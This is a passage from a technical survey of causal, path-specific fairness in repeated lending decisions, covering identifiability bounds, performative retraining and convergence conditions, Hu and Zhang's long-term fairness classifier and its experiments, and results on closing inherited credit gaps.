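The effect does not depend on the unknown q if a loan helps everyone equally. If a loan raised the chance of good credit by 0.25 at both credit levels, the effect would be 0.018 whatever the overlap. Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an exception to their result for a similar reason. The exception does not apply in the example, because the records show gains of 0.2 and 0.3 at the two credit levels.

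Miles and colleagues show how much the choice of assumptions can matter in real data. They studied 6,627 HIV patients in Nigeria on one of two drug combinations, and asked how much which combination patients took affected treatment failure through their adherence. Toxicity complicates the question because it depends on the drugs and affects both adherence and treatment failure. When the researchers ignored toxicity, they found a small negative effect through adherence. When they assumed no interaction between adherence and the complicating variables, they found a positive effect. Both estimates were statistically significant, but a test suggested that the no-interaction assumption was false. When they assumed monotonicity, they found no significant effect.

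Better records can narrow the range without such assumptions. Suppose half of each group is older and half is younger, and age affects only first-round credit. Among older people, 90% of s+ and 80% of s− have good credit; among younger people, 50% and 20% do. The overlap must then lie between 0.7 and 0.8 for the older half and between 0 and 0.2 for the younger half. The average overlap is therefore at least 0.35, which lowers the top of the range from 0.032 to 0.027. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops a related idea, using partial knowledge of a causal graph to exclude some hypothetical distributions and so tighten the bounds.

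### A substitute that data can determine

Another response is to estimate a different effect. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) examines a substitute that Díaz proposed in 2023. It replaces one of the witness's two values with a "recanting twin", a random draw from the same distribution.

The second bank could measure this effect in an experiment. It would make the first decision about each applicant from s− using a credit rating drawn at random from s+, and compare the results with those for ratings drawn at random from s−. The ratings from s+ raise the approval rate by 0.12, regardless of the applicant's real credit. Half of the applicants have good credit and gain 0.2 from a loan, and the other half gain 0.3, so the average gain is 0.25. The effect on second-round approval is 0.12 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.018.

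This is below the whole range for the original effect. In the original effect, the extra loans go to people with poor credit, who gain most from them, whereas the experiment spreads them over everyone. The substitute is still zero whenever the path has no effect on anyone, and it has the same sign as the original if the path affects everyone in the same direction. Le and colleagues simulated cases in which the path does not, and the two effects differed in sign in 5% to 43% of cases and gave different rankings of paths in 15% to 56%. The rate of disagreement depended strongly on the correlation between the witness's values under the two treatments, which nobody can observe.

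### Bounds for larger graphs

The four rows of the table are response functions, each of which specifies the value a variable would take for every combination of values of its direct causes. A binary variable with one binary cause has only four possible response functions, however complicated the noise is.

Wu and colleagues use this to bound path-specific effects in general. They treat the share of people with each combination of response functions as an unknown, require the shares to reproduce the observed data, and find the smallest and largest effects that remain possible. These bounds are as tight as the graph and the data allow. Because the data and the effect are both linear in the shares, the bounds can be computed by linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

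Checking a fairness limit then has three possible outcomes. The second bank meets a limit of 0.05, because its whole range lies below that limit, and violates a limit of 0.02. It is impossible to determine whether the bank meets a limit of 0.03.

The difficulty is the number of response types. A binary variable with k binary causes has 2 to the power 2ᵏ of them, which is 16 for two causes, 256 for three and 65,536 for four. If credit had five levels and depended on previous credit and the last decision, it would have 5¹⁰ types, or almost 10 million. The number of combinations also multiplies with each round. Wu and colleagues point out that when a kite is the only problem, only the witnesses need response types. For the regulator's choice of paths, credit in every round before the horizon is a witness:

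| Horizon | Combinations, all variables | Combinations, witnesses only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 32,768 | 4 |
| 3 rounds | 8.4 million | 64 |
| 5 rounds | 550 billion | 16,384 |
| 10 rounds | 6 × 10²³ | 17 billion |

These counts are for the loan graph with binary credit and an arrow from S to each decision. The reduction is large, but even the smaller problem becomes impractical over long horizons.

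Wu and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with one witness and no hidden factors. The true effect was 0.179, and the method bounded it between 0.177 and 0.184, while an earlier method had given a range from −0.26 to 0.27. They also generated data with a hidden factor that affected the variables, and bounded the effect for four groups of people with the same recorded features. Each of those ranges was exactly 1.0 wide, so they could not tell from the data whether the effect was positive or negative.

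### Hidden factors that persist

Hidden factors are likely when the same people return year after year. Family wealth, for example, may help someone keep good credit in every round without appearing in any file. Hu and Zhang assume there are none. How much harm a hidden factor does depends on which variables it affects.

Suppose wealth affects only credit. A member of s− with good credit has overcome a disadvantage, and so is more likely to come from a wealthy family than a member of s+ with the same credit. Group membership then helps predict later credit, even if S has no direct effect on it. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2012) explains this with a hallway light that either of two people can switch on. If one of them sees the light come on but did not touch her switch, she can infer that the other person did.

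The long-term effect is still identifiable in this case, but the transition factors in the product formula must condition on s+ and the person's whole history, because earlier credit also contains information about wealth. A formula that uses only the latest credit and decision will give the wrong answer.

Shpitser's general condition groups variables into "districts" when hidden common causes connect them, directly or through a chain. An effect is unidentifiable if S has one arrow into a district on an unfair path and another into the same district on a fair path. Suppose other lenders treat s− worse between rounds, which adds an arrow S → X₂, and the regulator counts their influence as fair but the inherited gap as unfair. Without hidden wealth, the effect is identifiable because S → X₁ can carry s+ while S → X₂ carries s−. If hidden wealth affects both X₁ and X₂, they belong to the same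 district and the effect is not identifiable, even though neither variable is a witness by itself.

Hidden influences on decisions cause a different problem. Loan officers may notice things in an interview that predict an applicant's future credit but that they do not record. The difference in later credit between approved and refused applicants then partly reflects what the officers noticed, so it does not measure the loan's effect. A classifier that uses only recorded information avoids this problem in the data it generates, but the bank has to train its first classifier on the officers' data.

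Some recent work uses proxies, recorded variables that carry information about a hidden one, as savings might for family wealth. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) uses them in graphs that contain both a recanting witness and hidden common causes, and *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) uses them when the witness is hidden. However, both estimate the effect of a path that bypasses the witness, such as S → Y₁ → X₂ → Y₂, so the regulator could not use either to estimate how much of the inherited gap runs through the bank's decisions.

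### Errors in the graph

All these results assume the graph is known. Hu and Zhang suggest learning it from data with algorithms for time series, but they warn that a learned graph may introduce further errors. Their experiments avoid this issue by giving the method the true rule for how features change.

An error in the graph can hide the fact that an effect is unidentifiable. Suppose an algorithm misses the arrow X₁ → X₂ in the second bank's data. X₁ then seems to affect later credit only through the decision, so the faulty graph has no witness and the calculation gives a single number. If the groups are equal in size, that number is 0.036, which is outside the true range of 0.022 to 0.032. Comparing the total approval gap in round 2 with the gap the graph implies would reveal the mistake, because the actual gap is 0.072 and the faulty graph implies 0.036.

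The opposite error is also possible. If family wealth made credit similar from one round to the next, an algorithm that assumes no hidden factors would draw an arrow X₁ → X₂ and wrongly imply that there is a witness.

The equations can be wrong even when the arrows are correct. Chiappa and Gillam fitted a linear model to data that also contained a non-linear effect of the sensitive attribute. This effect ended up in the model's noise estimates, which then differed between the groups. Predictions that treat such noise as a person's own characteristics will most likely be unfair.

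### Whether S can be switched at all

A more basic objection is that changing a person's race or sex and nothing else has no clear meaning. Someone who had grown up as another race might have lived in a different neighbourhood and gone to different schools, and would have been treated differently throughout their life. A path-specific effect seems even stranger, because it gives one person two values of S at once.

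The main reply replaces S with things that people can change. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) accepts the principle "no causation without manipulation" and splits a cause into components, one for each arrow that leaves it. In the usual example, smoking, a nicotine-free cigarette would remove the nicotine component and leave the others. A path-specific effect is then the effect of an ordinary intervention that sets some components to one value and the rest to another.

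This works well for the arrows from S to the bank's decisions, where the component is the group membership recorded in the file. Changing that entry and rerunning the classifier also removes the need for an assumption that Shpitser describes as untestable, namely that a person's credit under one value of S gives no information about what the decision would be under the other. The assumption is true by design if the classifier uses only the file and its own random numbers.

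The reply is weaker for S → X₁. The components of S would be things like schooling or treatment by earlier lenders, and each could affect credit differently. The 20-point difference in first-round credit combines them all, so anyone who calls it the effect of S has to say which components they imagine changing. Splitting S does not help with the regulator's question, because S has only one arrow into X₁ and the paths separate after that arrow.

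## Training a classifier on the feedback it causes

When a long-term effect is identifiable, a bank can compute it for any classifier it has in mind. Finding a classifier that keeps the effect small is harder, because each candidate would produce a different population of later applicants. Suppose the second bank approves a share a of applicants with good credit and a share b of those with poor credit. If the groups have identical transitions, the approval gap in round t is

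0.2 × (a − b) × (0.5 + 0.2a − 0.3b)ᵗ⁻¹

The 0.2 is the gap in first-round credit, a − b is how strongly the classifier favours good credit, and the last bracket is the share of the credit gap that remains after each round. The approval rates appear twice because they determine both who gets a loan in round t and who has good credit by then. With a horizon of five rounds, the gap is a fifth-degree polynomial, and a classifier with dozens of features has no formula this short.

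Hu and Zhang train a classifier, simulate the population it would produce, retrain on that population, and repeat until the classifier stops changing.

### From limits to penalties

The method starts from a constrained problem in which the bank looks for the classifier parameters θ that minimise total prediction loss over all T rounds while keeping long-term unfairness within a limit τ_l and per-round unfairness within a limit τₜ. The limits apply in one direction only. A classifier that favours s− by any margin satisfies them, because the difference between the approval probabilities is then negative.

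A classifier approves an applicant when its score h is at least zero. Approval rates therefore jump as scores cross zero, and a training algorithm has no slope to follow. Hu and Zhang replace the jump with a smooth convex function φ, for which they use the logistic loss, φ(z) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), in their experiments. They also rewrite the long-term gap as the approval rate under s+ plus the refusal rate under s− minus 1, so that both parts have a convex replacement. Finally, they turn the limits into penalties and minimise a weighted sum,

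l(θ) = λᵤ × utility loss + λ_l × long-term loss + λₛ × per-round loss,

with weights that add up to 1.

| Loss | What raises it | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Decisions that disagree with the recorded outcomes, summed over all rounds | The original records |
| Long-term | Approving people simulated under s+ and refusing people simulated under s− at the horizon | The simulated population at the horizon |
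| Per-round | Scoring the same applicants higher when their file says s+ than when it says s− | Simulated applicants in every round, averaged over rounds |

A classifier trained with fairness penalties can still exceed the fairness limits. If utility and long-term fairness have equal weight, a change that lowers the utility loss by 0.05 and raises the long-term fairness loss by 0.04 counts as an improvement, even if the gap already exceeds its limit. Hu and Zhang acknowledge that the resulting classifier may be less fair than the user required. Averaging the per-round loss loosens the constraint further, since a round well below its limit can offset a round above it.

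The smooth replacement also measures something slightly different from the gap. If every applicant has a score of zero, the classifier treats everyone alike, but the two parts of the long-term loss add up to 1.39 instead of 1, so the penalty is positive unless τ_l is at least 0.39. Scores further from zero increase the penalty, even if both groups have the same scores. The penalty therefore pushes the classifier towards scores near zero as well as equal scores, which may explain some of its loss of accuracy.

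The utility loss always uses the original records. A bank that trains on its loan officers' files therefore trains the classifier to be accurate for applicants as the officers' decisions left them, but fair for applicants as the classifier's own decisions would leave them. If the classifier's loans improved people's credit, the utility loss would not reflect the improvement.

### Repeated risk minimisation

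The algorithm has five steps:

1. Train an initial classifier on the records, without simulating its effects.
2. Draw first-round applicants from the distribution for s+. Let the classifier decide about them with S recorded as s−, draw their next-round features from the transition probabilities, and continue to the horizon. Do the same for applicants drawn from the distribution for s−.
3. Simulate the applicants for the per-round loss in the same way.
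4. Keep these simulated populations fixed and find the parameters that minimise the weighted sum.
5. If the parameters have moved by less than a chosen threshold, stop. Otherwise return to step 2 with the new classifier.

The procedure, repeated risk minimisation, comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which studies predictions that change the outcomes they are meant to predict. For instance, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it causes returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it causes.

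Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, where bias is how far the chance of heads is from 0.5. Suppose the coin's bias is 0.2 plus 0.2 times the bias that the model predicts. Starting from a prediction of 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and approaches the stable point of 0.25. The optimum under squared error is 0.33. Predicting a larger bias makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict, but retraining ignores this effect because it treats the latest data as fixed.

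Hu and Zhang's algorithm has the same limitation, because step 4 keeps the simulated populations fixed. Suppose the second bank raises its approval rates from 80% and 20% to 100% and 40%. The share of the credit gap that survives each round falls from 0.60 to 0.58, and the approval gap in round 5 falls from 0.016 to 0.014. On a fixed round-5 population, the change would not affect the approval gap. The algorithm will use the smaller credit gap in its next simulation, but it never accounts for a classifier's effect on that gap when choosing the classifier.

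Perdomo and colleagues assume that the institution deploys each model and observes what happens. Hu and Zhang do all the retraining in simulation, so no applicant is exposed to an unfinished classifier. To do this, the bank must know how decisions change people's features and have records that cover at least as many rounds as the horizon.

### When retraining converges

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues depends on three quantities:

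- The sensitivity ε is how far the data distribution can move, in 1-Wasserstein distance, for each unit of change in the parameters.
- The smoothness β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.
- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature the loss has as a function of the parameters.

Retraining two models once, each on the data it causes, multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ. The best parameters move less when the loss is more sharply curved (larger γ) and more when the data react more strongly to the model (larger ε). When ε < γ/β, the factor is below 1, so repeated retraining converges to a single stable point.

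Hu and Zhang invert the ratio in the condition, printing it as ε < β/γ. Their technical appendix derives the factor εβ/γ, which is below 1 only if ε < γ/β, but then inverts the ratio in its last line. Perdomo and colleagues give the correct condition, ε < γ/β, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* restates it. The error makes the guarantee look stronger than it is, because β is never smaller than γ.

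An example from *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that retraining can diverge when ε is between the two thresholds. The data consist of a single value, 1 + εθ, and the loss makes each retraining replace θ with (β/γ)(1 + εθ). When β/γ is 2, the correct threshold is 0.5 and the printed one is 2. If ε is 0.25, a model that starts at 0 moves to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and approaches 4. If ε is 1, which is between the thresholds, the model moves to 2, 6, 14 and 30, and keeps growing.

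### Why the guarantee has a horizon

In long-term fairness the sensitivity depends on the horizon. Let m be the largest distance between two possible values of a person's features, and let c limit how strongly a change in the parameters can alter the next round's features. Hu and Zhang prove that

ε ≤ 2mc(T − 1).

A change in the classifier affects all T − 1 decisions before the horizon, and each decision adds 2mc to the bound. The corrected theorem therefore guarantees convergence if 2mc(T − 1) < γ/β.

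With m = 1, c = 0.05 and γ/β = 0.5, the condition is 0.1 × (T − 1) < 0.5, which holds for at most 5 rounds. The printed condition would allow 20. Retraining may still converge at longer horizons, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The bound can be very loose because it adds up the effects of early decisions as if they never faded. If the second bank's two approval rates are the classifier's parameters, c is 0.5 and the bound is T − 1, or 9 for a horizon of ten rounds. The actual sensitivity does not exceed 1 at any horizon, because at most 70% of a difference in credit carries over from one round to the next.

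The proof is also more conservative than necessary. It treats the whole objective as if it depended on the new population, although the utility loss uses fixed records. It also ignores that the utility loss is summed over rounds, so the objective's curvature grows with the horizon. Suppose the utility loss and the long-term loss each have weight one half and the per-round loss has weight zero. Accounting for both facts, the factor in the five-round example is at most 0.2(T − 1)/(T + 1), which is below 1 for every horizon T.

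Longer horizons still weaken the fairness penalty relative to the utility loss, which gains a term every round while the penalty enters only once. This is why the horizon limit disappears. If the bank raised the penalty's weight so that it always counted as much as all the utility terms together, the guarantee would end at 10 rounds.

Hu and Zhang concede that the condition may be hard to meet in practice, and their own experiments do not meet it. The simulated features follow Gaussian distributions, which have no largest distance m. In training they also set negative penalties to zero, which makes the objective non-smooth, while the theorem requires it to be smooth. They found that the algorithm still converged as long as decisions had a reasonably small effect on features.

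### Convergence does not imply fairness

The theorem guarantees that the parameters converge, but it does not bound the gap when they do. For example, if both fairness weights are zero, the objective contains only the utility loss, which is the same in every iteration. The algorithm then converges as soon as it has trained the first classifier, which has no fairness constraint. The stopping rule does not depend on the gap either, so a bank has to measure the gap separately.

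*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable point can even be the worst model available. This happens in the earlier example if the data value is εθ instead of 1 + εθ, with β = 2, γ = 1 and ε = 0.4. Each retraining then multiplies θ by 0.8, so θ converges to 0. But a model with parameter θ has a loss of −0.3θ² on the data it causes, so every other model has a lower loss than the one at θ = 0.

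In this family of examples, retraining converges to the worst point when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Hu and Zhang's bound on ε enters that range at a horizon of four rounds in the five-round example, so convergence alone does not rule out such an outcome. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close when ε is small, with a distance of at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss can change with the data. But the optimal model for Hu and Zhang's objective is the one with the best weighted sum of utility and penalties, and it may still have a large gap.

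### The experiments

Hu and Zhang tested the method on two datasets. The first simulated 5,000 borrowers over 5 rounds. Each borrower was equally likely to belong to either group, but the groups started with different distributions of financial status. Repaying a loan raised a borrower's status, and defaulting lowered it by the same amount. Each round also added an increment that differed by group. The second dataset used 3,000 records and two payment features from a Taiwanese credit card dataset as the first round, then simulated three more rounds with the same rule.

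They compared their classifier with three others that treated all rounds as one static dataset: ordinary logistic regression, a model constrained to demographic parity, and a model constrained to equal opportunity. The long-term figure for each round is the gap at that round.

| Simulated borrowers, round 1 → round 5 | Accuracy | Per-round unfairness | Long-term unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.912 → 0.917 | 0.152 → 0.174 | 0.058 → 0.340 |
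| Demographic parity | 0.735 → 0.725 | 0.212 → 0.232 | 0.180 → 0.481 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.829 → 0.814 | 0.010 → 0.020 | 0.080 → 0.352 |
| Hu and Zhang | 0.801 → 0.692 | 0.012 → 0.002 | 0.040 → 0.002 |

The long-term gap nearly vanished under Hu and Zhang's classifier and grew under the other three. But by round 5, their classifier was 22.5 percentage points less accurate than the unconstrained one.

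Judging by the per-round figures, the classifier seems to have lost accuracy because its decisions depended little on financial status. By round 5 it hardly used group membership and approved both groups at almost the same rate, even though the unequal increments had been widening the gap in financial status between them. To do this, it must have either given financial status little weight or approved or refused nearly everyone.

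The demographic parity model had a larger long-term gap than the unconstrained model in every round. It also had the highest per-round unfairness. A model that equalises approval rates on data pooled from all rounds may have to treat people with the same features differently by group, and those differences need not suit any particular round.

| Taiwanese credit data, round 1 → round 4 | Accuracy | Per-round unfairness | Long-term unfairness |
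|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.828 → 0.816 | 0.015 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.433 |
| Demographic parity | 0.830 → 0.841 | 0.063 → 0.069 | 0.038 → 0.397 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.824 → 0.813 | 0.072 → 0.078 | 0.006 → 0.295 |
| Hu and Zhang | 0.648 → 0.687 | 0.006 → 0.006 | 0.064 → 0.003 |

On the credit card data, Hu and Zhang's classifier had the largest gap of the four in round 1 and the smallest at the horizon, the only round that the long-term penalty covers. The loss of accuracy by the last round was 13 points, less than in the other experiment.

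Both experiments are close to a best case, because the algorithm was given the true rule by which features change and the test used the same rule. If the rule had to be estimated, any error in it would affect every simulated round. The tables also don't show how much results varied between runs, though the differences in the long-term gap at the horizon are too large for that to matter much.

### Fairness penalties that disrupt retraining

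The penalties in Hu and Zhang's method are convex by construction, at least for a linear classifier. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that more familiar fairness penalties can remove the conditions that retraining needs to converge. The paper measures fairness by whether a model predicts equally well for each group and whether each group keeps using the system, so its constraints are not path-specific, but the difficulty with convergence is the same.

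One of their examples shows how ordinary retraining can reach an unfair stable point. A model predicts a single number for everyone. The true value is 1 for the 70% of users in one group and 0 for the 30% in the other. The best prediction is 0.7, which gives a squared error of 0.09 for the larger group and 0.49 for the smaller. Users leave a system that predicts badly for them, so the larger group's share rises to 74%. The next model predicts 0.74, and the process continues until the smaller group has gone. The final model predicts 1, which is correct for every remaining user, so retraining no longer changes it.

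In another example, applicants can inflate their features, and one group can inflate them twenty times as much as the other. Retraining raises the approval threshold from 0.5 to 0.625 to offset the inflation. Every decision about the group that can inflate more is then correct, but 12% of decisions about the other group are wrong.

An obvious remedy, adding a penalty on the variance of the groups' losses in each round of training, can make the objective non-convex. The penalty squares the difference between two losses, and the square of a difference between convex functions need not be convex. Jin and colleagues give an example with two equal groups and a penalty of strength 0.6 in which the objective curves downwards at some parameter values, so the convergence theorem no longer applies. The example does not show that retraining fails to converge, because its data never change and exact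 retraining would settle after one step.

Their example with distributionally robust optimisation does show a failure. This method trains for the worst mix of groups within some distance of the current mix. One group has the value 1 and the other −1, and each group grows when the prediction moves towards its value. If the first group's share of users is 40%, the method trains as if that share were 60% and predicts 0.2. The share then grows to 60%, so the method trains as if it were 40% and predicts −0.2. The model alternates between these two predictions for ever.

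Jin and colleagues propose three replacements:

- A group penalty adds the square of each group's loss, weighted by the group's size. Losses are never negative, so their squares remain convex.
- An individual penalty adds the average squared loss over all people, and so does not require anyone's group membership.
- A re-weighting method gives more weight to groups that had higher losses in the previous round.

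All three converge to a stable point if the data react weakly enough, but a stronger fairness penalty lowers the sensitivity they can tolerate. Their framework lets the next population depend on the current one as well as on the model, so even without a penalty it requires ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. Hu and Zhang's algorithm does not need this stricter condition, because every simulation starts again from the same first round. With a fairness strength of ρ and a largest possible loss of ℓ, Jin and colleagues replace β by (2ρℓ + 1)β for the two penalties and by (ρℓ + 1)β for re-weighting. If β/γ is 2 and ℓ is 1, the sensitivity must be below these values:

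| Fairness strength ρ | Either penalty | Re-weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.077 |

A stronger penalty may not make the stable point fairer, because it changes the population as well as the model. Jin and colleagues prove that strengthening the penalty never increases the difference in losses between groups, but only for the group penalty and two groups whose sizes change while their members' data stay fixed. The proof also assumes that the larger group always has the lower loss and that a bigger difference in losses makes the group sizes more unequal.

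In their simulations, with 10,000 people from two groups and with a credit dataset divided by age, ordinary retraining led to the largest differences in loss, and stronger penalties reduced them. Fairness also improved for a small neural network trained on images of digits, a case the theorem does not cover, although two of the three methods were unstable at the highest strength.

Jin and colleagues criticise Hu and Zhang for requiring a fully known causal model. Their own method does not need one because it retrains on the data that each deployed model produces. But without a causal model, it cannot distinguish fair causal paths from unfair ones, and every model deployed during retraining is used to make decisions about real people.

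### Stability under weaker conditions

Research in 2026 has shown that retraining is stable under much broader conditions, though mostly without fairness constraints. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers outcomes that are the sum of a stable signal, which does not depend on the model, and feedback proportional to the model's prediction. If the feedback is three times the prediction, each round of ordinary retraining roughly triples the predictions, so they grow without limit. A strong enough penalty on large predictions makes retraining converge however strong the feedback is. In the same example, a penalty of 6 in Hardt's formula makes each new prediction one seventh of the signal plus three sevenths of the old prediction, so the predictions settle at a quarter of the signal.

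The penalty affects both whether retraining converges and where it settles. Without the penalty, the problem has a stable point at minus one half of the signal, which would rank everyone in reverse order. Ordinary retraining never reaches that point, but a bank whose only criterion was stability would have to accept it. The penalised version preserves the ranking in the stable signal, so if that signal contains an inherited gap between the groups, the predictions will contain one too.

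In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) drop assumptions about how people respond and let the institution choose at random among several models. The models must come from a no-regret algorithm, one whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. The mixture is then stable even if people's responses jump abruptly or depend on the whole history of deployed models.

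Outcomes often respond abruptly to predictions when decisions depend on a threshold. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 if it is above. Ordinary retraining alternates between 0 and 1, and no single model is stable. A mixture of two predictions, one just below one half and one just above, is stable up to a negligible error, because the outcomes average one half and no other fixed prediction would fit them noticeably better.

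Randomising also avoids a computational obstacle. Farina and Perdomo cite a result by Anagnostides and colleagues that, once εβ/γ exceeds 1, finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete, or as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows how to find a stable mixture with few deployments, even when the feedback is strong.

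This stability has a drawback in lending, because two identical applicants could get different decisions depending on which classifier the lender drew from the mixture. If the loss included fairness penalties, the guarantee would cover only the mixture's average loss, so one of its classifiers could still have a large fairness gap.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) deals with data that change for outside reasons as well as in response to the model, as applicants' finances do in a recession. The outside influence makes the data less sensitive to the model, so each retraining brings the model closer to the current stable point than the original theorem guarantees. But the stable point moves from round to round, and after a large outside shock the model may be far from the new stable point.

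## Removing an inherited gap through later decisions, and the conflict with fairness in each round

Retraining can settle on a stable classifier while a gap in credit persists between the groups, because part of the gap arises along paths that bypass the classifier. Hu and colleagues separate the paths from S to an applicant's later features into those that run through a decision, such as S → X₁ → Y₁ → X₂, and those that bypass the decisions, such as S → X₁ → X₂. A new classifier changes only the effect along the paths through decisions. To give both groups the same credit at the horizon, the bank's decisions must therefore have an opposite effect large enough to cancel the effect of the paths that bypass them.

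### Cancelling a gap with loans

If the second bank had made no loans in round 1, 55% of s+ and 45% of s− would have good credit in round 2, so 10 points of the gap don't depend on lending. Lear and Zhang use the same imaginary policy of refusing everyone to isolate the part of a disparity that comes from the environment alone.

Loans raise both shares, and the rule for granting them determines which group gains more:

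| Rule in round 1 | Points added by loans, s+ | Points added by loans, s− | Credit gap in round 2 | Direct effect of S in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual classifier (80% of good credit, 20% of poor) | 13 | 11 | 12 | 0 |
| Approve everyone | 23 | 25 | 8 | 0 |
| Approve only applicants with poor credit | 9 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Usual rule for s+; for s−, all with good credit and 87% with poor | 13 | 23 | 0 | 43 |

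The first three rules do not use S. No rule that uses only current credit can reduce the round 2 gap below 4 points, and the rule that reaches 4 points lends only to people with poor credit. If the bank never ranks poor credit above good credit, the smallest gap it can reach is 8 points.

The last rule closes the gap, but it approves 93% of s− and would approve only 50% of the same people if their files listed them as s+. Some other rules close the gap with a smaller preference for s−. Among rules that never rank poor credit above good, the smallest direct effect that closes it in one round is 35 percentage points, which would require the bank to approve everyone in s− and 65% of s+, regardless of credit.

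Hu and colleagues count such a preference as unfair. Their per-round measure is the absolute difference between the approval rate of s− and the rate the same people would get with s+ in their files. Unlike the one-sided limit of Hu and Zhang, it also penalises a bank that closes the gap by favouring s−. Hu and colleagues trade off the two kinds of unfairness and the prediction loss in a weighted sum. They acknowledge that a classifier may not be able to close the gap, and leave open the question of when it can.

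### Spreading the preference over several rounds

In the example, the conflict is much milder over a longer horizon because the inherited credit gap shrinks even under the usual classifier, to 2.6 points in round 5. If the bank approved 85% and 25% of s− at the two credit levels instead of 80% and 20%, the gap would be gone by then. That is a 5-point preference in each of four rounds, whereas closing the gap in a single round requires at least 35 points.

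This works only if the groups have the same transitions. Suppose again that the chance of good credit in the next round is 0.05 lower for s−. The paths that bypass the decisions then add to the gap in every round. Under a rule that ignores S, the credit gap never falls below 6.3 points, even if the bank lends only to people with poor credit. If the bank approves everyone, the gap settles at 8.3 points. To keep the gap at zero, the bank would have to favour s− permanently. It could do this by approving all members of s− with good credit and 43% of those with poor credit, which favours s− by 21 points on average.

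### Formal results for a single round

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tier Balancing*, prove an impossibility result that does not depend on a ban on using S. In their model, each person has a hidden "tier", such as socio-economic status, that equals their probability of repaying. Each round multiplies the tier by 1 ± α_D ± α_Y and caps it at 1. The first sign is plus after an approval and minus after a refusal. The second is plus if the person would repay and minus otherwise.

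Suppose α_D is 0.2 and α_Y is 0.1, and a person's tier would be 0.6 in the advantaged group and 0.4 in the disadvantaged one. Each tier is then multiplied by 1.3, 1.1, 0.9 or 0.7. The first tier is 1.5 times the second, and no two multipliers have that ratio, so no decision can make the tiers equal in the next round. Tang and colleagues prove that one round generally cannot close the gap. It can do so only if everyone's two tiers happen to have one of the right ratios, or in extreme cases, such as when everyone would repay but only one group gets loans.

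The theorem applies even to lenders who use group membership freely. Its target is stricter than that of Hu and colleagues because each person's tier must be the same whichever group they belong to. Hu and colleagues require only that the groups have the same distribution of features, which the second bank can achieve in one round. The theorem does not rule out closing the gap over several rounds.

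Tang and colleagues also prove, under further assumptions, that a lender who approves exactly those who would repay widens the gap. A counterfactually fair lender can narrow it in some cases, but this result assumes that α_Y is zero, so that only decisions affect tiers. Since the decision is the same in either group, an approval would raise tiers of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.72 and 0.48, widening the gap, while a refusal would lower them to 0.48 and 0.32, narrowing it. The gap therefore shrinks only when the lender refuses people or when the higher tier reaches its maximum.

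Tang and colleagues simulated 20 rounds with counterfactually fair predictors, starting from the 2003 credit scores that Liu and colleagues had used. The gap narrowed until about round 12 and then widened again.

### When lending more closes the gap

Jabbari and Wang (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion about long horizons in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*. They define the price of fairness as the largest share of its maximum profit that a lender could lose by keeping the groups' mean scores within α of each other. In a single round, it approaches 100% as α approaches zero, even if the groups' score distributions are almost identical.

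Over many rounds, an investment policy can bring the price close to zero. The lender approves everyone whose score a loan is expected to raise, including people on whom it expects to lose money at first. Their scores climb to the maximum, where they are profitable and no gap remains between them. Jabbari and Wang allow a different rule for each group, but this policy applies the same rule to both, so in their model a lender can close most of the gap without using S in its decisions.

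The result depends on several favourable assumptions:

- People with the same score have the same chance of repaying in both groups. A disadvantage like the 0.05 in the second bank's transitions would break this symmetry.
- People whose scores a loan would be expected to lower never get one, so any gap among them remains. The tolerance α must be large enough to allow for this.
- In one version, defaults must be very rare among everyone else. If the advantaged group leads by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the default rate has to be far below 10%. The other version drops this requirement but makes the lender observe the results of several loans before it updates a score.

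In a simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, the investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than three alternatives: one that maximised profit in each round and two that limited the gap in each round. The simulation did not satisfy every assumption of the theorems, which suggests that the result holds somewhat beyond those assumptions.

How much a per-round constraint conflicts with the long-term goal also depends on the constraint. Lear and Zhang consider benefit fairness, which requires that people who would gain equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one. Benefit fairness removes the policy's immediate contribution to the disparity if both groups have the same mix of potential gains over time, but otherwise it may not. The second bank's usual classifier satisfies benefit fairness, yet its loans help s+ more than s−. Lear and Zhang tested a benefit-fairness penalty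 in three simulated lending environments. The penalty tended to lower profit. It reduced the long-term disparity in one environment and made little difference in the other two.

### Training inside a learned simulator

To find a compromise between the two kinds of fairness, a bank must predict how each candidate classifier would change its applicants. Hu and Zhang's earlier method needed the true equations for this. Hu and colleagues learn a simulator from past records instead, in three phases:

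1. They fit a classifier to the recorded decisions, so that it imitates the old decision rule.
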